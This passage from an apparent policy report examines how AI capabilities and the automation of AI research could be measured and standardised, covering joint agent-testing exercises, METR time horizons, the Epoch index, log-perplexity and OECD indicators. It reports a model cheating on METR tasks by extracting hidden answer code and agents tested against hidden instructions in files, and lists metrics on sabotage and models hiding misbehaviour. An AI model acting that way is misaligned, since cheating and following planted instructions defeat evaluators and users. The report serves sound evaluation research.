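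A GLMM requires more assumptions than an average, though the analyst can check some of them. Neither method corrects for a badly chosen set of questions. Benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random from a defined population, and they may deliberately pick hard ones or ones that are easy to grade. A confidence interval doesn't account for the resulting bias.

A measurement standard would also have to specify the formula for the interval. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, while the simple formula above gives 76% to 90%. The Canadian figures match Wilson's formula, which statisticians often prefer for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. The difference is small, but it could affect whether a model's interval includes a threshold.

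### What the joint tests found

Members have also tried out methods in three published joint testing exercises. The third, on AI agents, is the most relevant to research automation. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on it for nine of the ten members, all except the United States.

The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and treated the models' scores as secondary. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. For the fraud and leaks tests, the participants assembled 158 tasks, half on each risk, mostly from public datasets. Institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including French and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged each agent's full record of reasoning, tool use and final output. People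 then graded the same records and could refer to the judges' verdicts. If each agent attempted every task once in all nine languages, there would be 2,844 records.

Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime, and the agent passed only by refusing. In others, an innocent task led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data or money, and the agent passed only if it neither followed them nor refused the task. A third group, used only to test for leaks, contained ordinary requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which included a password.

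The participants measured the pass rate, the share of tasks that human graders marked as a pass, and the discrepancy rate, the share on which a judge model disagreed with the human. How these rates are defined affects the results. In the third group, an agent that couldn't operate its tools failed the task, so it could look unsafe when it was only incapable. The two rates also have different denominators, because only the discrepancy rate leaves out tasks that graders couldn't assess. If graders pass 60 tasks out of 100, fail 30 and can't assess ten, the published formula divides by all 100 and gives a pass rate of 60%. Leaving out those ten would give 67%.

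In a follow-up, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested agents on 12 routine tasks, including taking on a new employee. They looked for five kinds of leak, including failure to recognise that a password is sensitive and failure to distinguish an internal audience from an external one. They found that agents could mishandle sensitive information even when nobody was attacking them, and that automated and human graders might disagree because they understood a task or its context differently.

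The exercise was a limited test of the method. The tools were simulated, which avoided real harm but made the tasks less realistic. One of the judge models officially supported only English. Singapore ran the main fraud and leaks tests for everyone, while France and South Korea ran variations. The exercise therefore provided more evidence about translation and grading than about whether separate laboratories would get the same score from the same procedure.

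### Keeping the questions secret

NIST addresses leaked test questions differently, by running the tests itself. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), announced in July 2026, keeps the questions in a closed testing environment. Organisations can submit a dataset to learn how leading models perform on it, or a model to learn how it compares with others, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle both images and text.

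Participation is voluntary, and the programme will expand in four phases, beginning with a limited number of outside models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets.

The Network advises evaluators to read a benchmark's questions before relying on it, but most outsiders won't be able to do that with AITE, which protects its questions by keeping them secret. They will have to trust NIST's judgement that the questions measure what they should. The programme also tests only submitted models, so it would show what a model can do in genomics but not how much of a developer's research the model carries out.

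### How guidance could become a formal standard

The most direct route is NIST's zero draft on testing and evaluating AI. NIST says the draft will give organisations a general framework for setting their own objectives and requirements and working out how to test for them. NIST planned a chapter on turning objectives into requirements and then methods, a process that resembles the first steps of the Network's guidance.

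Someone would have to turn the advice into requirements, which standards express with the word "shall". In its zero draft on documenting AI, NIST explains that an organisation must meet a "shall" requirement to validly claim that it conforms, but that the word doesn't oblige anyone to use a voluntary document.

Parts of the Network's guidance would work well as requirements in a standard. An auditor could use the logs to check a requirement such as "The evaluator shall not use the final questions for tuning", and could also check rules about recording the model's version and reporting a confidence interval. But the Network also tells evaluators to consider whether a benchmark's difficulty suits their purpose. An auditor could confirm that they had considered this, but could not easily confirm that they had chosen well. A standard based on the present guidance would therefore be strongest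 on record-keeping and reporting.

### The case for institutes as a route into standard-setting

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that the institutes are particularly well placed to contribute because they are government bodies with technical staff, a mandate to work internationally and the ability to bring national experts together. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) added that the institutes' expertise and funding could improve standards and speed up their development.

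The record since then gives both claims some support. Members discussed evaluation practices in December 2025 and had finished a document by the following July, while SC 42's report on benchmarking took more than a year and a half to go from committee draft to publication. The Network's text also covers problems that SC 42's report barely mentions, such as models that cheat on tests. But this comparison overstates the Network's advantage, because its members postponed the hardest subjects and didn't need to win a ballot of national bodies.

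An institute's priorities can also change with its government's. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This matters for standards because people must maintain them for years, and an institute may lose its staff or mandate sooner.

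Membership of the Network doesn't give every country equal influence. A country that can't run a test will struggle to challenge the result. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the documented roles of all ten members in the three joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from grading answers to designing tasks, including ten on fraud in the third exercise, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. They relied on published documents, which can't show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

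Fort proposed three groupings through which institutes could work on standards: the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in 2024, the United States and China with or without the other signatories, and a globally inclusive group. She thought all three could work in parallel. The Network is closest to the first, so it can't provide the agreement with China that a standard for frontier developers would need. In SC 42, China, India and other countries outside the Network can at least vote on a text.

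The institutes therefore seem more useful for drafting and testing methods than for replacing the standards bodies. They could write the first version of a method and have several laboratories run it independently on the same model before a committee votes on whether to make it a standard.

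## Measures of general capability that a standard could adopt

The institutes' guidance covers how to run a test, but evaluators must decide what to measure. A standard for frontier AI would probably need at least one measure of general capability, because nobody can predict which skill will matter. Four plausible candidates are METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, log-perplexity, and a set of indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). To be useful in a standard, a measure should give an outside laboratory the same result as the developer, treat developers alike, and be hard to game. It should also be able to register improvements beyond today's best models and relate to regulators' concerns. None of the four meets all these conditions.

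### Time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people with relevant expertise typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage rather than its speed, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

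The original suite combined two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new shorter tasks. The tasks in this suite took people between one second and 16 hours. METR later enlarged it. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can grade the results. Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

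METR times the tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Because these people know little about the project beforehand, METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks instead.

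The model then attempts each task six times, inside a scaffold that METR has chosen and adjusted on a separate, smaller set of tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b · (log h − log t)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

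The estimated time horizon depends greatly on the chosen success rate. On the older suite, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. A curve through both points has a *b* of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extending the same curve gives the last two rows of this table.

| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
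|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (calculated) |

The 99% figure is unreliable. METR doesn't report horizons at that success rate because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the table shows why a standard would have to specify the success rate. A company that can run an agent ten times and easily recognise a good result may care about the 50% figure, while one that leaves an agent unsupervised needs a much higher rate.

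The 50% figure is an average across tasks of that length, not a model's chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check its statistics. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who treats each doubling of the horizon as an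 equal step will misjudge how fast models are improving.

Rerunning the tests is harder because METR keeps some tasks private and usually takes at least one to two weeks to do an evaluation, including checks for cheating.

### Three scores for one model

Those checks can decide the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of handling the runs in which the model had cheated.

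| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

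METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest was far outside the range that the tasks can measure, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual rule gives the most ordinary-looking number, but it treats a model that cheated as unable to solve the task honestly, which may be false. METR also suspects that the wording of instructions and prompts affects how often models cheat. If so, two laboratories that word them differently could get different horizons for the same model, even if they follow the same rule for scoring cheating.

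METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion, the one a regulator would most want, on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on the time horizon.

### A ceiling made of tasks

A test can measure a model's capability only if it includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models all score near its maximum. METR's suite ran into this problem early in 2026. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

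The obvious remedy, adding longer tasks, is expensive. If five people each spend 40 hours on a task, METR has to pay for 200 hours of skilled work to place one point on the curve. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and published its new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

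That weakness supports an older criticism of the time horizon. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, chosen from too narrow a circle. METR accepts much of the first point. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone grades the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a single figure for "AI" would be misleading.

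Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, went further and compared the charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that OpenAI's horizon on real work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Company data also has problems, since staff choose which tasks to give an agent and outsiders can't check how success was judged. But Naam's comparison is a good reason for regulators not to infer directly from METR's chart how much real research a model can take over.

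### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on a model much like the one NIST recommends for estimating the difficulty of questions, but applied to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (C − D)))

where *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three together from a large table of scores, in which most models have taken only some of the benchmarks.

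Epoch can compare an old model with a new one despite the gaps in the table. The two may share no useful benchmark, because any test hard enough to challenge the new model is too hard for the old one. But models released between them have taken both easy and hard tests, which links the estimates. The equation determines only the differences between models, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

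Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *s* of 0.1. A model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 160 would score 73%, a difference that is easy to detect. Models at 190 and 200 are also ten points apart, but they would score 98.2% and 99.3%, and a handful of badly written questions could hide that difference. The index can therefore keep rising only as long as someone keeps producing harder benchmarks.

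It is also affected by differences in how people ran the benchmarks. A test harness is a scaffold together with its prompts and tools. If a better harness raised the first model's score from 50% to 73%, that benchmark alone would suggest a gain of ten points, although the model had not changed. A common harness, like a common prompt, may suit one developer's models better than another's. If each developer uses its best harness, the comparison is between products and not just models, and a small company may lack the engineers to build a good one. METR compromises by trying out scaffolds before the main test. In its early work, it used one scaffold for most models and a slightly modified version for OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A standard could require one score with a common harness and another with the developer's own.

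A major advantage of the index is that anyone with the table of scores can recalculate it. It is also harder to game than a single benchmark, because training a model on a few leaked tests would affect only part of the score. Its main weakness is the assumption that one number explains results on every benchmark. A model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else could get the same score as a model that is fairly good at everything, even though the first would be much more useful for automating AI research. The points also have no everyday meaning. Forecasters sometimes convert index scores into time horizons, but Naam argues that these extrapolations greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

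### Log-perplexity

Time horizons and the Epoch index both depend on tasks that go out of date. Log-perplexity avoids this by measuring how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is its average prediction error on text it has not seen:

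log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 using natural logarithms.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure for comparing developers and for shared safety standards, including limits on development, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He also released figures that companies normally keep secret. The percentages below are the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

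| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |

Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative, partly because he thinks pretraining creates most of a model's underlying ability. He argues that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, draw that ability out for particular uses. He also points to OpenAI's record of measuring perplexity while the tests of finished models kept changing. Most tests from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were saturated by GPT-4.

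Log-perplexity would also work as a measure however much of the research AI did itself. Pachocki thinks that discussion of automation concentrates too much on AI replacing researchers and too little on what would happen if AI made discoveries about pretraining. He compares this with mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before one model suddenly began to solve them. He writes that something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Log-perplexity would show the resulting jump in the quality of base models (models after pretraining and before any later training), but not its cause. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes most of that to long-term research and computing investment.

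#### Comparing one developer with another

The first of the four difficulties Pachocki lists is that developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal codebase. He chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers most, and he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* described the test set as a fixed snapshot of company code. Outsiders without this code can't reproduce the figures. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage if they have trained on other code by the same engineers.

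Developers also divide text into tokens differently, which changes log-perplexity even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models give a 1,200-byte passage the same overall probability, with a total prediction error of 240 nats. If the first model divides the passage into 300 tokens and the second divides it into 240, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Converting the total error to bits and dividing it by the length in bytes gives both models 0.29 bits per byte.

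Microsoft has already compared one of its base models with one of OpenAI's. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the proposal and reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The numbers were comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) and, with permission, OpenAI's test set. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that developers might need to report bits per byte and use other test sets. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* had already compared base models this way on code, question answering, science and mathematics.

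A month earlier, Suleyman had told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. That claim rested on private tests. In November he put MAI-2 Base only "in the same ballpark", although he may have meant a different model. The November statement was more useful to outsiders because he included a number and named the test set.

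A government institute could make such comparisons routine by keeping a secret body of text and running every developer's base model on it. NIST's evaluation programme similarly keeps its questions in a closed environment. The text would need to cover more than code. Developers would have to give the institute the probabilities their base models assign to each token, which are often unavailable in the finished products.

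#### From prediction to capability

The second difficulty is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki wants to track it because improvements have brought new abilities, but he says nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, made much the same point in reply. A regulator could therefore learn from a score that a new ability was likely, but not whether to test for cyberattacks or for skill at AI research.

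Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also questioned how strong the link is. Almost everything about AI models improves over time, so log-perplexity would fall as mathematical ability improved even if the fall did not cause the improvement. He still thinks every frontier developer should publish its scores.

A model with a lower perplexity score isn't necessarily more accurate, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) attributed to researchers at Google DeepMind. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains that a model which becomes more confident must also become sufficiently more accurate, or its score will get worse. Suppose two models choose between two possible tokens. One always gives its favourite a probability of 70% and is right 75% of the time, so its log-perplexity is 0.57. The other gives its favourite 99%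 and is right 85% of the time, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.70, because confident mistakes are penalised heavily. This problem probably matters less for large differences between generations of models than for small differences between rivals.

#### What happens after pretraining

The third difficulty, which may be the most serious, is that log-perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet over much of that period, by Lee's figures, METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about three hours for GPT-5.

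This also makes the measure easy to game if a high capability score has unwelcome consequences. A developer could leave its base model alone and put its effort into later training. It could also train on text unlike the test set, which would make the model score below its real ability. A developer that wanted to impress investors could instead train on text resembling the test set.

#### An unknown floor

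Text is never completely predictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero. Nobody knows its lowest possible value, which Pachocki calls the unknown floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would remove only about 17%. He expects the score to fall more slowly near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in ability. The same drop in score would then represent different gains in capability at different points on the scale, a problem Fithian also found with time horizons.

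#### How others replied

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* noted that neither the post nor TechCrunch's report on it named another developer that had agreed to the proposal. Microsoft and researchers at METR viewed the proposal favourably. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to measuring computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

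The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the company's measurement method. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and critics weren't sure the graph corrects for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but notes that there is little test data.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote. It has said it prefers to evaluate capabilities directly, and it had recently sold shares to the public, so securities law may have restricted what it could disclose until mid-December. Mowshowitz would at first accept scores that can't be compared between companies, because the trend within each company is already informative. That seems right for monitoring a single developer, but a shared limit would need common test text and units, which don't exist yet.

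### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, took a very different approach. Its indicators compare AI with people on nine scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, and a system at level 5 can do everything that the corresponding human ability involves. Moving up a level is supposed to require a clear qualitative change, so a system can improve a great deal without reaching the next one.

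According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. On each scale, experts rate AI at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably. They use formal tests where these exist, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, so the experts use their own judgement where evidence is missing. They estimate performance at the higher levels even where they lack solid measurements. Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024, some looking at the whole framework and others at the scales in their own field.

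Experts can rate abilities that no benchmark covers, but an outside group could follow the same process and reach a different level. The reviewers also found that some scales compare AI with average human performance and others with experts.

Developers can't use the indicators to compare their models, because each rating describes the best that AI in general can do, and a particular system may not match it. This removes most of a company's incentive to game the ratings, but the OECD could also raise a rating without identifying the developer responsible.

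Current AI systems rate well below the top of the scales, and because human abilities change slowly, the scales' descriptions should stay valid for longer than a list of test questions. The ratings go out of date much faster. The OECD finalised the first ratings in November 2024 and planned to update them in early 2026. If time horizons double every four months, which is how Newsroom America described the original METR trend, they grow about tenfold in the 14 months from November 2024 to January 2026.

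The OECD indicators are the easiest of the four measures for a non-specialist to understand. They were designed for policy on education and work, where a government may have years to respond. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. That level would be reached far too late to warn of the automation of AI research, because a system could automate most of the research while still being very bad at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

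## How the automation of AI research is measured

A capability score shows what a model can do in a test. How much research the model does inside a company also depends on whether researchers trust it with the work, which systems it is allowed to use, and how long people take to check its results. On CORE-Bench, for example, a model has to rerun a published paper's code on its data and confirm the findings. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. The scores don't show how often a company's researchers need to reproduce a paper, or whether they now have a model do it. Anthropic concludes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies.

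Benchmarks also cover research unevenly. Most deal with software engineering, and few test whether a model can come up with good ideas or choose between them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) similarly criticizes the tasks behind METR's time horizon. Adapting a small, old language model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

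### Fourteen metrics in four groups

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Center for the Governance of AI, proposed 14 metrics to fill these gaps. The metrics are meant to track the extent of automation and its effects on the pace of AI progress and on human oversight. On oversight, the paper focuses mainly on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by giving researchers more time to check work.

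Experimental metrics come from testing AI systems, survey metrics from questioning staff, operational metrics from monitoring daily work, and organisational metrics from a company's accounts, staffing and rules.

| Group | Metric | What it records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Real research is messier than test tasks |
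| Experimental | Comparison trials | Results of people, AI, and both together on the same tasks | The gap depends on how skilled the people are |
| Experimental | Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch | A model told to misbehave may act unlike one that does so unprompted |
| Experimental | Misalignment tests | Tendency and ability to cheat, deceive or sabotage | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
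| Experimental | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | The gain may have causes other than AI's help |
| Survey | Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of AI use and time saved | Novelty can inflate the estimates |
| Survey | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
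| Operational | Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | The software misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Operational | Defects | Share of AI-generated work with faults, by level of review | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI's |
| Operational | Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research | AI systems may hide some attempts |
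| Organisational | Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and output of researchers | Funding or strategy can also change staffing |
| Organisational | Computing use | Computing power devoted to each activity | Companies may define the activities differently |
| Organisational | Capital share | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | Prices can change the share |
| Organisational | Permission lists | What AI may do, and with how much human approval | Approval may be a formality |

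Outside evaluators can collect some of the experimental data themselves by testing any model they have access to and recruiting people for comparison trials, though skilled participants are expensive. If teams of people and AI beat AI working alone, people still add something. Their contribution is oversight if the trial has them review the AI's work, but not if they do half the tasks separately. Red-teaming a company's oversight systems requires the company's help, because a realistic test has to copy its internal set-up.

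Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring progress directly. If reaching a fixed score takes half as much computing power as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled. But the size of the gain can depend on the scale of the comparison. Chan and colleagues cite a study that compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A standard would therefore have to specify the scale of the comparison as well as the score.

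Companies hold the survey data, and the answers are hard to trust. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

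The survey on high-stakes decisions would help to show whether AI is directing research as well as assisting with it. After a decision to launch a large training run, for example, staff would report whether AI drafted the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. A company could add these questions to the form that managers already complete to approve a run, but it would first have to define which decisions count as high-stakes. It would also be reluctant to publish the answers because they would reveal its strategy.

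Operational data is stored in company logs, and collecting it usually requires building software. The defect rate a company records can depend on how closely it reviews the code. If it finds faults in 8% of the AI-generated code it reviews closely and 3% of what it reviews lightly, the likelier explanation is that close review finds more faults, rather than that the lightly reviewed code has fewer.

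Most organisational data already exists in accounts and staff records. Outsiders can estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn, and computing use from spending figures, though not in much detail. Capital share is the easiest of these metrics to calculate. If a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, its capital share is 80%. If computing prices then double and nothing else changes, the share rises to 89%, even though AI is doing no more of the research than before.

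Headcount could rise at a company that automates its research quickly, contrary to what people expect, because AI may make each researcher more valuable until automation is complete.

Because of these weaknesses, Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, growing AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising. They also warn that many of the metrics record automation only after it has happened. For the more sensitive metrics, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

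### The share of code that AI writes

Companies often quote a simpler figure, the share of new code that AI writes. Google's parent company put it at 50% early in 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all reporting 75% or more later that year. News reports on the same Anthropic publication gave different figures. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline put the share at over 90%. The two figures may cover different kinds of code.

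A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean that AI has replaced human work. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines of code a week and AI adds another 4,000, AI's share is 80%, even though people write as much as before. The share also doesn't measure whether the extra lines are useful. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they used to, according to The Decoder, but the real gain in productivity is unclear.

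A measurement standard could at least settle what to count. It would have to specify whether AI-generated lines still count as AI-generated after a person rewrites them, and whether discarded code counts at all. The code-editor company Cursor has already proposed a standard for labelling AI-generated code, which would also help trace defects.

Outsiders can also measure how closely people review code in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that output had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for automated accounts. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say, but anyone can check the count. Outsiders cannot make this measurement on a frontier developer's private code.

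### Epoch AI's task list and automation scale

Code is only one product of research. To cover the rest, Epoch AI based its approach on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks they involve. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Its closest entry to an AI researcher lists tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an engineer does.

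In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of more than 60 tasks done at frontier AI developers. The tasks are grouped into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating. Each category has subcategories; "running", for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping products available to users. Joe Kwon worked on both this list and the 14 metrics.

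Epoch's researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Level | Name or effect | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing | Do the work |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for instance with lookups or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
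| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch calls these ratings "quite subjective". The list of tasks also involves judgement. Its compilers split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times, and other people might split it differently. Suppose 15 of 60 tasks (25%) are at level 4. If someone divides one of those 15 into five smaller tasks, all still at level 4, the share rises to 19 of 64 (30%), although the research has not changed.

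Some of the tasks may also disappear. AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate with one another in other ways. They might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out much of their work.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

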